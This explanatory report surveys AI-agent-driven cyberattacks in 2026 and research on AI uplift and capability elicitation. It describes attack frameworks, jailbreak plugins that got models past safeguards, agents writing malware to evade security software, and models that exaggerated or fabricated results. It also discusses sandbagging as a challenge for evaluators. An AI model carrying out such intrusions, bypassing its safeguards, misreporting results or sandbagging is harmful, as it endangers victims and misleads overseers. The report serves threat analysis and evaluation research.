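Nobody knows how many people use ARTEX for intrusion. Researchers found more than 1,600 of its control consoles open to the internet in early November, and Cisco Talos found more than 700 for PentAGI. These totals could overcount intruders, because some consoles belong to legitimate testers, or undercount them, because the scans miss consoles behind firewalls, where a careful attacker would put them. Cisco Talos connects malicious use of ARTEX mainly with financially motivated criminals and with groups linked to China.

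### Google's November findings

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) followed on November 16. Otto (2026) summarises the main findings in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Two open-source frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI, had appeared in activity aimed at an American aerospace organisation and at organisations across Asia. A group linked to China was building its own framework, probably for espionage. Google's analysts also described a system they named exploit_agent, which they believe ran the first cyberattack with no human involvement at any stage.

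The system combines several agents with both leading hosted models and models running on the attackers' own machines. It watches for security patches in widely used software, infers which flaw each patch fixes, then writes and runs an attack on it. Patches have always revealed the flaws they fix, but automating this work leaves software companies' customers less time to install them.

Investigators obtained the system's code, supporting scripts and victim data from a server the attackers used. The victim data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. One script deleted hidden access tools left by rival intruders, so others had already broken into at least some of the targets.

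Google inferred the rest from that material. It called the operators Russian-speaking because the code contained Russian comments, and named no group or state. These comments are suggestive, but a programmer could have copied or planted them. The claim of full automation covers only the intrusion, since somebody built the system, set it up and paid for the models. One configuration file marks where to enter access keys, which may mean the author expected other people to run the system. But Google didn't describe exploit_agent as a public project, so it is weaker evidence than ARTEX for the spread of shared techniques.

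Google also counted 22 zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) under attack in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Systems like exploit_agent start from published patches, so the increase shouldn't be attributed to them.

Automated attacks still seem to fail often, based on the analysts' observations about PHP, a programming language behind many websites. After its developers patched two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. Attack programs have become easy to draft, so a good part of a framework's value probably comes from testing the drafts and discarding the failures.

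### Warnings from governments

Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the country's first attacks involving AI agents on November 24. The agency wrote in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* that every such attack it knew of had succeeded. Constantin (2026) reports in *Swiss cyber chief* that two days later the agency's director, Florian Schütz, gave Swiss public radio and television slightly different figures: five confirmed cases and four break-ins. Three of the five targets operated critical infrastructure, and attackers got into two of them. None of the attacks caused a major outage.

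Four out of five is not the success rate of these tools, because victims have more reason to notice and report attacks that worked, and an agent that gives up after a few failed attempts looks like the automated scanning every internet-facing system receives. The agency also said the number of attack agents reachable online, such as ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, had almost doubled since October.

In one of the campaigns Italy's cybersecurity agency had seen, the intruders used DeepSeek Harness, a public harness, with a plugin for offensive work that also got the model past its safeguards. One agent assigned tasks and checked the results, while five others handled separate stages, from gathering information to keeping access after a break-in. According to Otto's summary, the agents needed only hours to break into many systems. They ran side by side with nobody helping them, and sometimes wrote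 new malicious code on the spot to get past security software.

The Italian agency concluded that such frameworks let poorly organised attackers achieve results that used to require skilled people and money. That conclusion needs evidence about who ran the software and what they could have done without it, which is much harder to get from a compromised network than the number of agents and their roles. In Sky TG24's *Attacchi hacker in Italia, trovate tracce d'azione di agenti AI* (2026), the agency's head, Andrea Quacivi, focused on the victims, warning executives that outdated technology with unpatched flaws could prove fatal.

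By November, the American cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to numerous incidents affecting federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. It published a guide with Canada's cyber centre on December 1. Otto adds that people have linked these frameworks to recent breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board, which runs university entrance tests. The link could be anything from a console found on an attacker's server to a similar pattern of traffic, so those three cases deserve some caution until investigators publish more.

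CISA wrote that the frameworks let attackers work faster and on more targets, but don't change the techniques they use or the flaws they exploit. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's information-security office, warned of a possible "avalanche" of attacks if autonomous attacks become available at bargain prices. Canada's government said it might take some public web pages offline while it applied patches.

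### General-purpose agents in place of attack frameworks

Attackers don't need a harness built for hacking. Some have connected a general-purpose agent, the sort people use for programming or office work, to a model and security tools.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported the best-known early case, which dates from that September. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had got into a small number of them, according to the report. Anthropic said the AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people had stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. The attackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools. They had to check Claude's output because it exaggerated results and sometimes contained fabricated ones.

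Outside researchers doubted the percentage, and some complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that would let others check its account. Even if agents did carry out 80 to 90% of the steps, that share may be of little use in judging whether the campaign could have gone ahead without experts. If agents run a thousand scans and a person chooses the victim, the agents have done nearly all the actions, but the person has made the most important decision. Because the attackers used Anthropic's hosted model, the company could at least see their sessions.

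In two cases from the summer of 2026, operators used the open-source Hermes Agent. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, disclosed the first on July 30. A Chinese-speaking operator had misconfigured the agent and exposed the whole workspace to the internet, including target lists, credentials, scripts and session logs. According to Tenable, Unit 42 judged with moderate confidence that this person worked from Zhuhai, in southern China.

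The logs are unusually good evidence of which actions were the agent's and which were the operator's. Hermes Agent, running a DeepSeek model, scanned on its own for weaknesses in two kinds of workflow software. The operator achieved the confirmed successes by hand against other systems, stealing data from three Citrix network devices and running commands on 11 Marimo servers, which host programming notebooks.

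Tenable treats the case as confirmation that the barrier to this kind of attack is collapsing, because one person had built tools comparable to those used in Taiwan. The evidence fits at least as well with someone who already knew how to break into systems using an agent to search for more systems to target.

The intrusion in Taiwan ran from July 1 to 4, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed it on August 13. The operator combined Hermes Agent with another open-source agent, OpenClaw, and added software that coordinated up to eight sub-agents at a time. Starting from one government portal, the agents mapped 21 connected systems, took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records. The operation then spread to the nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies, government IT suppliers and an official email system.

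Most of the detail comes from Dream Security, which analysed a 160-megabyte archive from the operation. One of its executives called the degree of autonomy unprecedented in an attack on a government. Tenable prefers "near-autonomous", following Kevin Surace, who runs the security company TokenCore. Surace pointed out that people still chose the targets, set the objectives and put the framework together. He also said that people got the model past its safeguards, but Tenable writes elsewhere that the agents did that themselves.

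The agents' most independent work led to no confirmed break-in, according to Dream Security. Without instruction, they followed a link in the portal's code to a public documentation site, downloaded sample programs for the government's sign-on system and searched them for flaws. The actual breaches came from flaws that standard testing would have found.

The attribution to China has only one source. The operator's internal messages were in the simplified characters used in mainland China, while the stolen data was in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, and the order of targets matched known Chinese intelligence interests. Taiwan's ministry did not name a state. Tenable thinks the operator is slightly more likely to be a contractor close to the government or a patriotic hacker than someone directly sponsored by the state. It also considered whether someone had planted the clues.

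Tenable scored these two operators and JADEPUFFER, its name for the actor behind the database extortion that Sysdig documented, at similar levels of ability. The three have no known connection, and Tenable attributes the similarity to free tools that impose the same way of working on everyone. If Tenable is right, this strongly supports the idea that capability spreads through shared harnesses. But the evidence is one company's scoring of three cases, and Tenable sells products that address the weaknesses it describes. Using the same models against the same easy targets could also produce similar results.

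### Framework, model or weak target

For most of these cases, investigators have named the kind of weakness that let the intruders in, and sometimes the model as well.

| Case | Model | Weakness | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks of the kind used in Switzerland | Not named | Default or easily guessed passwords; known software flaws | Swiss NCSC |
| ARTEX campaigns | Mostly DeepSeek's Flash models | Neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services | FBI |
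| exploit_agent | Leading hosted models and local ones | Flaws that a new patch had just revealed | Otto |
| Unit 42's operator | A DeepSeek reasoning model, for scanning | Known flaws in several products | Tenable |
| Taiwan | Not named | Weak passwords, misconfigured systems and exposed administration pages | Tenable |

The victims could have fixed almost everything in the third column. Schütz said that an agent "cannot get into a system" without a flaw, and the flaws here were mostly ordinary. But patching alone would not have been enough. Tenable found no single catalogued software flaw behind the Taiwan intrusion, so a fully updated system with weak passwords would still have been vulnerable. exploit_agent also targets organisations that patch regularly but not immediately. The Swiss agency now recommends installing critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours.

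Weak passwords and old software were common long before 2026, so they can't explain why automated intrusions increased that year. A framework makes it practical to try many more targets, including obscure ones that would not have been worth a skilled person's time. VAPOR PANDA's operator could work on 200 organisations in 11 days because agents did the repetitive parts in parallel. A competent person without agents might have breached any one of the victims, but could hardly have worked on all 200 organisations in that time.

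The model's share is harder to estimate. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, September 2026) describes a test in which the American consultancy had 18 models try to break into a live network. Only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness then closed the gap between Mythos and the rest, which suggests that the other models had much of the necessary ability but couldn't organise it. This agrees with the university network test, where GPT-5 did far better in ARTEMIS than in an older harness.

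Attackers can connect ARTEX to the strongest hosted models from Anthropic or OpenAI, and some do, but most use cheap models that rarely refuse. Against targets this weak, an intruder apparently gains more from running an adequate model for a long time than from using the best one. Attackers might prefer the strongest models against a better-defended network.

These frameworks still need an adequate model, and models cheap and capable enough for billion-token campaigns are recent. ARTEX came out in July 2026 and intruders were using it by August, but recent models may also have contributed to the intrusions that followed. None of these investigations could separate the two causes by swapping models and harnesses, because incident responders can only study the ones the intruders used.

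In the break-ins with the best evidence, it seems that weak defences made each one possible and the framework multiplied the number of attempts. The model had to be good enough for the agents to keep going without constant help. The Unit 42 case is an exception because its confirmed break-ins depended on a person who knew what to do.

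## Whether shared techniques make up for missing skill

A beginner who downloads a skill file or an attack framework gets something an experienced person built. Whether the beginner also benefits from that person's experience depends on how much of the skill people can put into text and code, and on how much of it the model already has.

### Know-how that is hard to write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for the part of a skill that people can't fully put into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he summed this up as "we can know more than we can tell". An earlier book of his gives the example of a cyclist, who stays upright by steering in the direction the bicycle is falling. Polanyi worked out that, for a given lean, the sharpness of the turn is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists could state this rule, and nobody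 learns to ride by reading it.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 paper based on interviews with bomb designers. The designers had test records and powerful computer programs, but the programs simplified the physics. Designers needed judgement to know when to trust a calculation about an untested design, and they learned it over years of working with older colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design and testing stopped for long enough, this skill could die out even if the documents survived, and people would have to partly reinvent the bomb. They also looked at earlier weapons programmes, including the Soviet one. Soviet spies had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb by 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test its copy until August 1949. A uranium shortage caused some of the delay, so the case doesn't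 show how much was due to missing know-how.

Some know-how is tacit only because no expert has bothered to write it down. A skill file can store this kind of knowledge well, as the flood-risk skill in SkillsBench did by naming the right statistical distribution. The ability to judge whether a result is correct is harder to store. A harness can test for correctness only if someone has found a way to define it in code. An attack framework can divide an objective into tasks, but a person still has to choose an objective worth pursuing. Manual skill can't be stored at all. A file can describe what healthy cells look like under a microscope, but the reader still has to learn to keep them alive.

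Because the model was trained on an enormous number of worked examples, it may have learned good practices that no author ever stated as a rule. Anyone with access to the model could then use some of that know-how without having a file that contains it.

Shared techniques should make up for more of the missing skill in hacking than in laboratory work, because an agent can do almost all of an intruder's work by typing commands.

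### What people on crime forums report

The Cambridge forum study, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, by Hughes, Collier and Thomas, is the broadest evidence on ordinary offenders. It draws on more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages from over 15 years. A search for AI keywords in discussions begun after October 2022 found 97,895 threads up to December 10, 2025.

Software sorted the threads by topic, and two researchers read 3,203 of them closely. They chose 600 of these at random, with half spread across the topics. A language model running on their own computer identified the other 2,603 as about AI-assisted coding. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

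The threads picked by the language model were longer and more detailed. On their own, they would have suggested that AI-assisted coding was a major activity on the forums, when the random samples showed it was a small one. About 80% of the threads the model picked were relevant, but it almost always failed to identify the kind of experience a thread described, so its count of 106 threads about someone overcoming a barrier with AI is of little use.

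Hughes and colleagues found that AI mostly helped people who could already program. These users broke a job into ordinary steps and used a chatbot in place of a web search or a reference sheet, often for lawful work. Several of them warned that someone who doesn't understand the code can't tell which part has broken or ask the chatbot the right question. Beginners got little out of the tools and often did better with ready-made scripts.

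Those scripts had been circulating for years. A ready-made script gives a beginner much of what a skill file promises, because someone experienced has written it and got it working. Sharing had therefore made up for a good deal of missing skill before chatbots existed, which left AI less to add. So the finding doesn't show that sharing fails to make up for missing skill.

Programming is also a fairly small part of most cybercrime. Offenders need customers and a way to turn stolen goods into money, and they have to keep their accounts from being closed. Better code doesn't solve those problems. Newcomers who want to belong to a group of hackers can find company and a reputation to work for on the forums, which they won't get from a chatbot.

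Hughes and colleagues found no thriving exchanges of prompts for writing malicious software and no market in agents for running criminal services. Part of their argument is that if AI were turning beginners into capable offenders, sellers would be advertising it and someone would be writing tutorials. This is a fair argument about forums that anyone can join. It is weaker for people who prefer to keep a working method to themselves, and the study didn't cover invitation-only groups.

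### The forums after January 2026

The researchers later extended the collection to July 10, 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read a new sample of 575. From January, people on the forums began using Claude for programming on a large scale, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. They also began requesting and advertising skill files, which Hughes and colleagues say are in high demand.

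Newcomers still complained of poor results. Complaints about code that its owners couldn't maintain became much more common. People also often announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that nobody would pay for it. People used agents mainly for dull administrative work and running automated accounts.

This is the study's closest evidence on whether shared techniques help beginners, but it is weak. It shows that people wanted skill files, but not whether those who obtained one did better than those who didn't. The complaints could come from beginners who had never used one. The demand suggests that people expected the files to be useful, although the same forums were full of sellers offering fake access to Claude.

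The collection ends in the month in which ARTEX was released, so it can't show whether attack frameworks changed matters for beginners that autumn.

### One low-skilled attacker

A case from early 2026 looks different. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June, analyses more than 1,000 agent sessions from a single attacker. He had broken into a server and was using it as a base for further attacks. The server's owner noticed, downloaded the attacker's working directory and gave it to the researchers. Claude Code and Codex had been running on the server, so the directory contained his prompts, the agents' actions and the models' written reasoning.

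The logs and other files documented at least 14 company break-ins. Many of the attacker's prompts were as vague as "recon this", according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. Claude then looked up the target's exposed services, found possible weaknesses, wrote the attack code, checked that it had worked and collected the data. OALABS concluded that the agent supplied much of the structure and technical ability the attacker seemed to lack.

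His mistakes support that view of him. He asked Claude to improve his CV, which gave his full name and education, and he later revealed his home internet address. But he wasn't helpless. He routinely took over other people's Claude installations, including a software developer's, although Claude helped him with that theft too.

The analysis does not establish his success rate. Fourteen known breaches in 1,000 sessions is about one for every 70, but many sessions dealt with other things, and a single break-in could take several sessions. The number of companies he attacked without success would be better evidence of how well vague prompts work.

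The logs also contain no sign that he made any money. Claude wrote reports that put a dollar value on the stolen data, and he eventually got a list of ways to profit from it, including extortion and selling access. He may have earned something outside the recorded sessions. If he didn't, he was in the same position as many of the forum users, who could produce the software but couldn't make money from it.

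### When the model supplies the skill

The OALABS case, often taken as proof that AI lets beginners break into companies, is much weaker evidence that shared techniques do. The attacker used two ordinary coding agents that their developers provide to every customer, and the models wrote many of his tools. If vague prompts were enough, most of the skill came from the model, and a forum's collection of prompts would have added little.

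He still needed a harness, but it didn't have to be specialised or built by other criminals. That fits the tendency for stronger models to make detailed instructions unnecessary. He used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which OALABS notes were already at least a generation behind the best models.

Anthropic draws a similar conclusion from a separate extortion case, in which the attacker gave Claude Code a file describing his preferred methods. The company calls the file "simply a preferential guide". Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions, such as how to enter a network and which data to take. The file may have made the work more consistent, but most of the ability doesn't seem to have come from it.

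Vague prompts don't always work so well. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) previewed a Cisco Talos study of prompt logs and other files that attackers and security testers had left exposed. One apparent novice, who was looking for flaws that companies pay outsiders to report, told the model to find critical bugs of every kind and to be more creative, and grew frustrated with the results. The model also frequently asked for proof that he had permission. The OALABS attacker could go after any company that looked weak, but companies that pay for bug reports have probably already had many people look for the easy flaws.

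Another operator in the same study wrote equally short prompts, including "u do it". He was not a programmer, but he ran a bulk-mail system and understood how email providers limit and block senders. When a report listed all 2,050 messages sent as delivered, he recognized that this was implausible and made the model look for the fault. His expertise led him to question a result that a beginner might have welcomed, so the length or vagueness of a prompt is a poor guide to its writer's skill.

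Even he couldn't catch every problem. The digital signatures that help providers recognise genuine mail failed throughout the recorded period, and in much of the logs the model was repairing problems that its own earlier changes had caused.

A third operator had saved his working method in a persistent instruction file. It required the agent to run several research agents before writing code for any new service, and to record the results in a set way. Cisco Talos rated him as an intermediate operator and a weaker programmer. His list contained 9,180 hosts, and the output held data from 54 targets. The software mislabelled some security flaws, and some features didn't work as described. Anyone who copied his files would have inherited these faults along with the useful parts, and would have needed more skill than his to notice them.

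Cisco Talos concludes from cases like these that a person's existing skill largely determines what they achieve with AI. Novices got working but limited tools that they couldn't improve, while experts built far more capable systems. One apparent novice obtained software for flooding websites with traffic and seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, but he then had to argue with the model over every repair.

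That conclusion is plausible, but the researchers judged skill from the same logs that recorded the results. An attacker whose project failed was likely to look like a novice because it failed. Rating people's skill before they started would make for a cleaner comparison.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) puts more weight on how far AI has narrowed the gap. It describes a hacktivist, several people seeking money and a state espionage operator who each kept up campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic says such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. However, this account doesn't establish that AI replaced expertise, because it would also fit experts who used AI to do the work of a team.

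### Novices in a biology laboratory

A randomised trial can show whether AI improves people's results, which captured logs can't, because the trial assigns access to the AI at random. If the groups are large enough, a difference in results should be due to the AI rather than to the kind of person who chooses to use it. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better a person does at a task with AI help than without it.

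*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial of practical laboratory work. Earlier trials were very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with eight participants and another with ten.

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

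The five tasks ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to producing a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Together they imitated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

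The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Five of the 76 people without AI did so (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

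So few people succeeded that the trial was too small to support a stronger conclusion. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The results showed signs of a modest benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance), and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps across four of the tasks, and a larger share of the AI group reached the step in 21 cases. In a combined analysis of all five tasks, which they devised after seeing the results, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues therefore consider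 an effect above that range unlikely for the models of that time.

The participants' experience fits the idea that some know-how is hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Sterile technique and the look of healthy cells are probably easier to learn from a video than from a written answer. Over the weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less useful, while the group without AI became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

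But the trial also suggests that people can learn some of these skills without a teacher. More than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells through repeated attempts and ordinary online resources, far more than the researchers had expected. Molecular cloning, the DNA assembly task, was much harder. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for it, and participants didn't know enough to notice. So at least some of the difficulty came from missing knowledge that could have been written down, rather than from poor manual skill.

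### Novices at a computer

AI helped novices much more when the whole task took place on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave questions and programming problems from eight sets of tests to 57 people with little biology experience. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems and used either the internet alone or the internet and a choice of several AI models.

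The study was only partly randomised. Forty-seven people with a technical background were randomly assigned to a condition, usually for a single task. The other ten answered many questions and switched in a fixed order between working with AI and without it.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) and other papers repeat the claim that novices were "4.16 times more accurate" with AI. That number is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the share of correct answers. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times. This is a large gain, but the novices still got most of the answers wrong with AI.

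On a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 0.277, compared with 0.051 for novices without it and 0.222 for experts who had the internet but no AI. Novices with AI also beat the experts on two of the other three tests with expert scores. The experts had at most half an hour per question, so these comparisons don't show that a novice with AI knows as much as an expert.

AI gave no advantage on one long virology design task, where participants averaged 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without it. All of them had received the scientific paper that contained the method. Zhang, Knight and colleagues suspect that this removed the step where AI would have helped most, which was finding the method. If so, the right document made up for the lack of AI, much as a good skill file can make up for a gap in what a model does unprompted. The result isn't firm, because some models refused parts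 of the task and the participants' instructions were missing a section.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares these two studies and infers that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The inference is reasonable because the studies used similar models, although the tasks differed in many other ways.

Both are based on models from mid-2025. Newer models would probably do better at the sequence analysis that many of the laboratory participants failed, but no published trial of similar size has tested them. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans with either Beam or the Chinese model Kimi K3. The company says the results were not statistically significant and the trial didn't measure tacit knowledge or laboratory skill. It has begun laboratory trials for more capable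 models.

### Whether better prompting would have helped

Neither of the two larger studies measured how much participants' prompting skill limited their gains. Hong and colleagues gave all participants the same four-hour course on using language models before dividing them into groups with and without AI. No group received extra training, a specialised harness or a set of skill files.

The trial does contain some indirect evidence, all from the cell-growing task. Participants who used the models more, or who uploaded more photographs of their work, did no better than those who did so less. Earlier experience with language models made no clear difference to how much AI helped. These are weak measures of prompting skill, since someone may send many messages because the answers are poor. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, so many participants left a useful feature unused.

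Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the models' high test scores and the novices' results. The tests may exaggerate how useful a model is to someone who can't recognise a wrong answer, or the participants may have been poor at getting the best answers from the models. Shared techniques could help a lot with the second problem but only a little with the first. The researchers also warn against using their result to predict what novices could do with a better interface or with tools built around the model.

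The computer-based study suggests more strongly that people got less from the models than they could have. On most tests, the best model alone outscored novices who had AI help. On one molecular biology test, for example, it scored 0.492 and they scored 0.253. Novices also tended to do better when they deferred more to the model. A simple harness that passed each question to a good model and submitted its answer would therefore have beaten many participants.

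In that situation, a shared technique can make up for missing skill by leaving the unskilled person out of the work. This is also roughly what happened when the OALABS attacker typed two words and let Claude continue. It works only where the model can do the whole job. On one set of difficult short-answer questions, assisted novices scored 0.278, higher than the best model's 0.211, and laboratory work still requires a person to carry out the physical steps.

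### Whether novices or experts gain more

The forum study and Cisco Talos both suggest that skilled people gain more from AI, while the computer-based biology study shows large gains for novices. Part of the disagreement comes from how people measure a gain. If AI raises a novice's chance of completing a task from 1% to 10%, and an expert's from 60% to 90%, the novice's chance rises by a larger factor, but the expert's rises by more percentage points.

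| Person | Without AI | With AI | Gain in points | Success multiplied by | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 10% | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Expert | 60% | 90% | 30 | 1.5 | 6 |

The expert gains more in percentage points, but the novice gains more by either of the other measures. The risk of misuse also depends on how many people are in each group. There are far more novices than experts, so a small rise in each novice's chance of success could add more successful attacks in total. But each expert's attack would probably do more damage, and an expert with agents can pursue many more targets at once.

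None of the studies can show which effect is larger. Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested experts without AI but not with it. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI helped people with more biology experience any more or less than others, but everyone in their trial was nearly a beginner. The attackers in the captured logs ranged from novices to experts, but no one knows what any of them could have done without AI.

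The forum study and the OALABS case conflict less than they seem to. Forum posts show what is typical among people who talk in public, whereas the OALABS logs show what was possible for one person who carelessly exposed them. If AI let one beginner in a thousand break into companies, the other 999 would still fill the forums with complaints, and the successful one might never post. His logs, if captured, would look like those in the OALABS case. Such rare successes may matter more than typical failures for estimating danger, but a single case isn't enough to calculate how rare they are.

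The trials, by contrast, can show what caused a difference, but only on safe substitute tasks. The laboratory participants had an easier exercise than a real attempt in some ways, because they didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. But they were also limited to eight weeks of part-time work and weren't allowed to study at home, which made the exercise harder.

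All of this evidence compares people with and without AI, or describes people who were already using it. To isolate what sharing adds, researchers would have to give novices and experts the same model, and also give half of each group the same skill files or harness. If the files helped novices on a safe intrusion exercise but not on a laboratory task, that would support the view that they can make up for missing knowledge but not for missing practice. If they helped neither group, the model was probably supplying the skill already.

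## How evaluators allow for techniques invented after release

Developers test a new model for dangerous abilities before release, using the best prompts and harnesses they have at the time. Users keep improving those techniques as long as the model is available, so a test result can become outdated even though the weights stay the same. For example, GPT-5.4 scored nearly twice as high on the repaired CORE-Bench when it ran in Codex instead of the leaderboard's own harness. If that benchmark had measured a dangerous ability, a developer relying on the lower score would have badly underestimated the model.

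Evaluators can allow for later improvement when they interpret the first result, or they can test the model again after release. Either way, they need a good first measurement.

### An elicitation exercise from start to finish

The UK's AI Security Institute uses a checklist for elicitation experiments. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an example protocol with more of the arithmetic (METR, 2024).

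Evaluators first choose a threat and decide what resources the attacker has. METR's protocol covers agents that can carry out harmful tasks from start to finish, including agents directed by someone who has stolen the weights. It doesn't cover models that only give an attacker good advice, which need a different kind of test. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, describes a group of attackers comparable to ten experienced security professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend on one operation. The code uses this description for protecting models against theft. Evaluators could make the same assumptions when they test a model's hacking ability, in which case a weekend's work on a harness would be too little.

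Next, they build a harness and tune it. METR uses separate sets of tasks for development and the final test, so that tuning a harness to the quirks of the first set doesn't inflate the final score. The AI Security Institute also runs a pilot study and looks for egregious failures. Under METR's protocol, someone reads the logs of failed runs to find out whether the model, a broken tool or a badly written task caused the failure. METR stops tuning when another team could not quickly and predictably raise the score.

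The evaluators also have to set a budget. For each task, METR allows at least twice as much for computing as it would cost to pay a person to do the work. A task that would take a $100-an-hour programmer eight hours gets at least $1,600. Under the EU code, 20 working days is long enough for most evaluations. Evaluators spend part of the budget on repeated attempts, because the same agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. If the range of plausible scores still includes the danger threshold, under METR's protocol they run more attempts or treat the model as having crossed it.

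Evaluators then compare the result with a baseline, usually the same model in a simple harness. The difference shows how much the tuning added. A small difference may mean that few easy gains remain, or that the evaluators tried the wrong things.

The last step is to add a safety margin for later elicitation. METR first converts the results into a single number of hours. It sorts tasks into levels, with level *L* containing those that take a person between 4^*L* and 4^(*L*+1) minutes. It adds up the average success rates at each level to get an overall level, then raises 4 to that power and divides by 60 to get the score in hours. A model that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the five lowest levels, and on none above them, has an overall level of 3.34 and a score of about 1.7 hours. A harness that adds half a level doubles the score. METR then increases the score by the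 safety margin before comparing it with a threshold.

### What a red team can stand in for

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* separates two purposes of the work done by a red team, the testers who play the part of attackers. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what people could get from a model by prompting it, building a harness or training it further. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what the model might do if inputs it receives in use trigger dangerous behaviour that the tests didn't.

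The human limit depends mainly on labour and skill. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the terrorists likely to act alone and are individually more skilled. The contractors can also read any published technique. But no red team can substitute for the whole research community, which may produce much better methods a year later. Redwood Research therefore recommends testing the model under current conditions and repeating the tests as harnesses improve.

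Shared techniques make this comparison harder than counting the people on each side. A lone attacker who downloads an attack framework benefits from the work of everyone who built it. The red team can use the same framework, but only if the developer repeats the test after its release. Neither can learn from a technique that stays within a private group.

A model may do worse in a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging when it is strategic. Evaluators can try to counter this by prompting a version of the model trained to help with everything, or by training the model on the dangerous task itself. Training removes sandbagging only if the behaviour also appears on the training tasks. Suppose a developer trains a model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others. If the model sandbags on only one of the test tasks, it could still appear incapable of that task.

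A developer needs both limits, since a harness written after release could draw out an ability that the model had never displayed in testing.

### METR's 2024 experiment

In March 2024, METR tried to estimate how large the safety margin should be. It measured how much OpenAI had improved GPT-4 as an agent after the initial training, and how much further METR could improve it.

The test had 195 fairly easy tasks in 12 families, including repairing a faulty server, building a small web service, estimating quantities and answering hard science questions. METR had not used any of these tasks to develop its agents. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, a limit METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need.

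Before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, the original GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks in a minimal harness that could run commands and Python code. The June 2023 version completed 30% in the same harness. METR estimates that OpenAI's changes added 26 percentage points, about as much as METR's most elaborate agent gained from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

METR then improved the harness in stages. It switched to OpenAI's structured format for calling tools and added tools for browsing, editing files, handling images and organising the model's reasoning. In the final version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one. This agent completed 38% of the tasks. The gain of 8 percentage points cut failures by about 11% and was not statistically significant.

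METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. But it was easy to elicit a model's abilities poorly. With the same model, two open-source harnesses, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's minimal one.

The estimate may be too high because METR chose tasks on which these agents seemed likely to differ and spent only a day or two on prompts for the original GPT-4. It may be too low because METR could train the model only through OpenAI's limited service and left several obvious techniques untried. Question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the score, while cybersecurity made up 2%, from two very easy exercises, so the experiment is weak evidence of what an attack framework adds.

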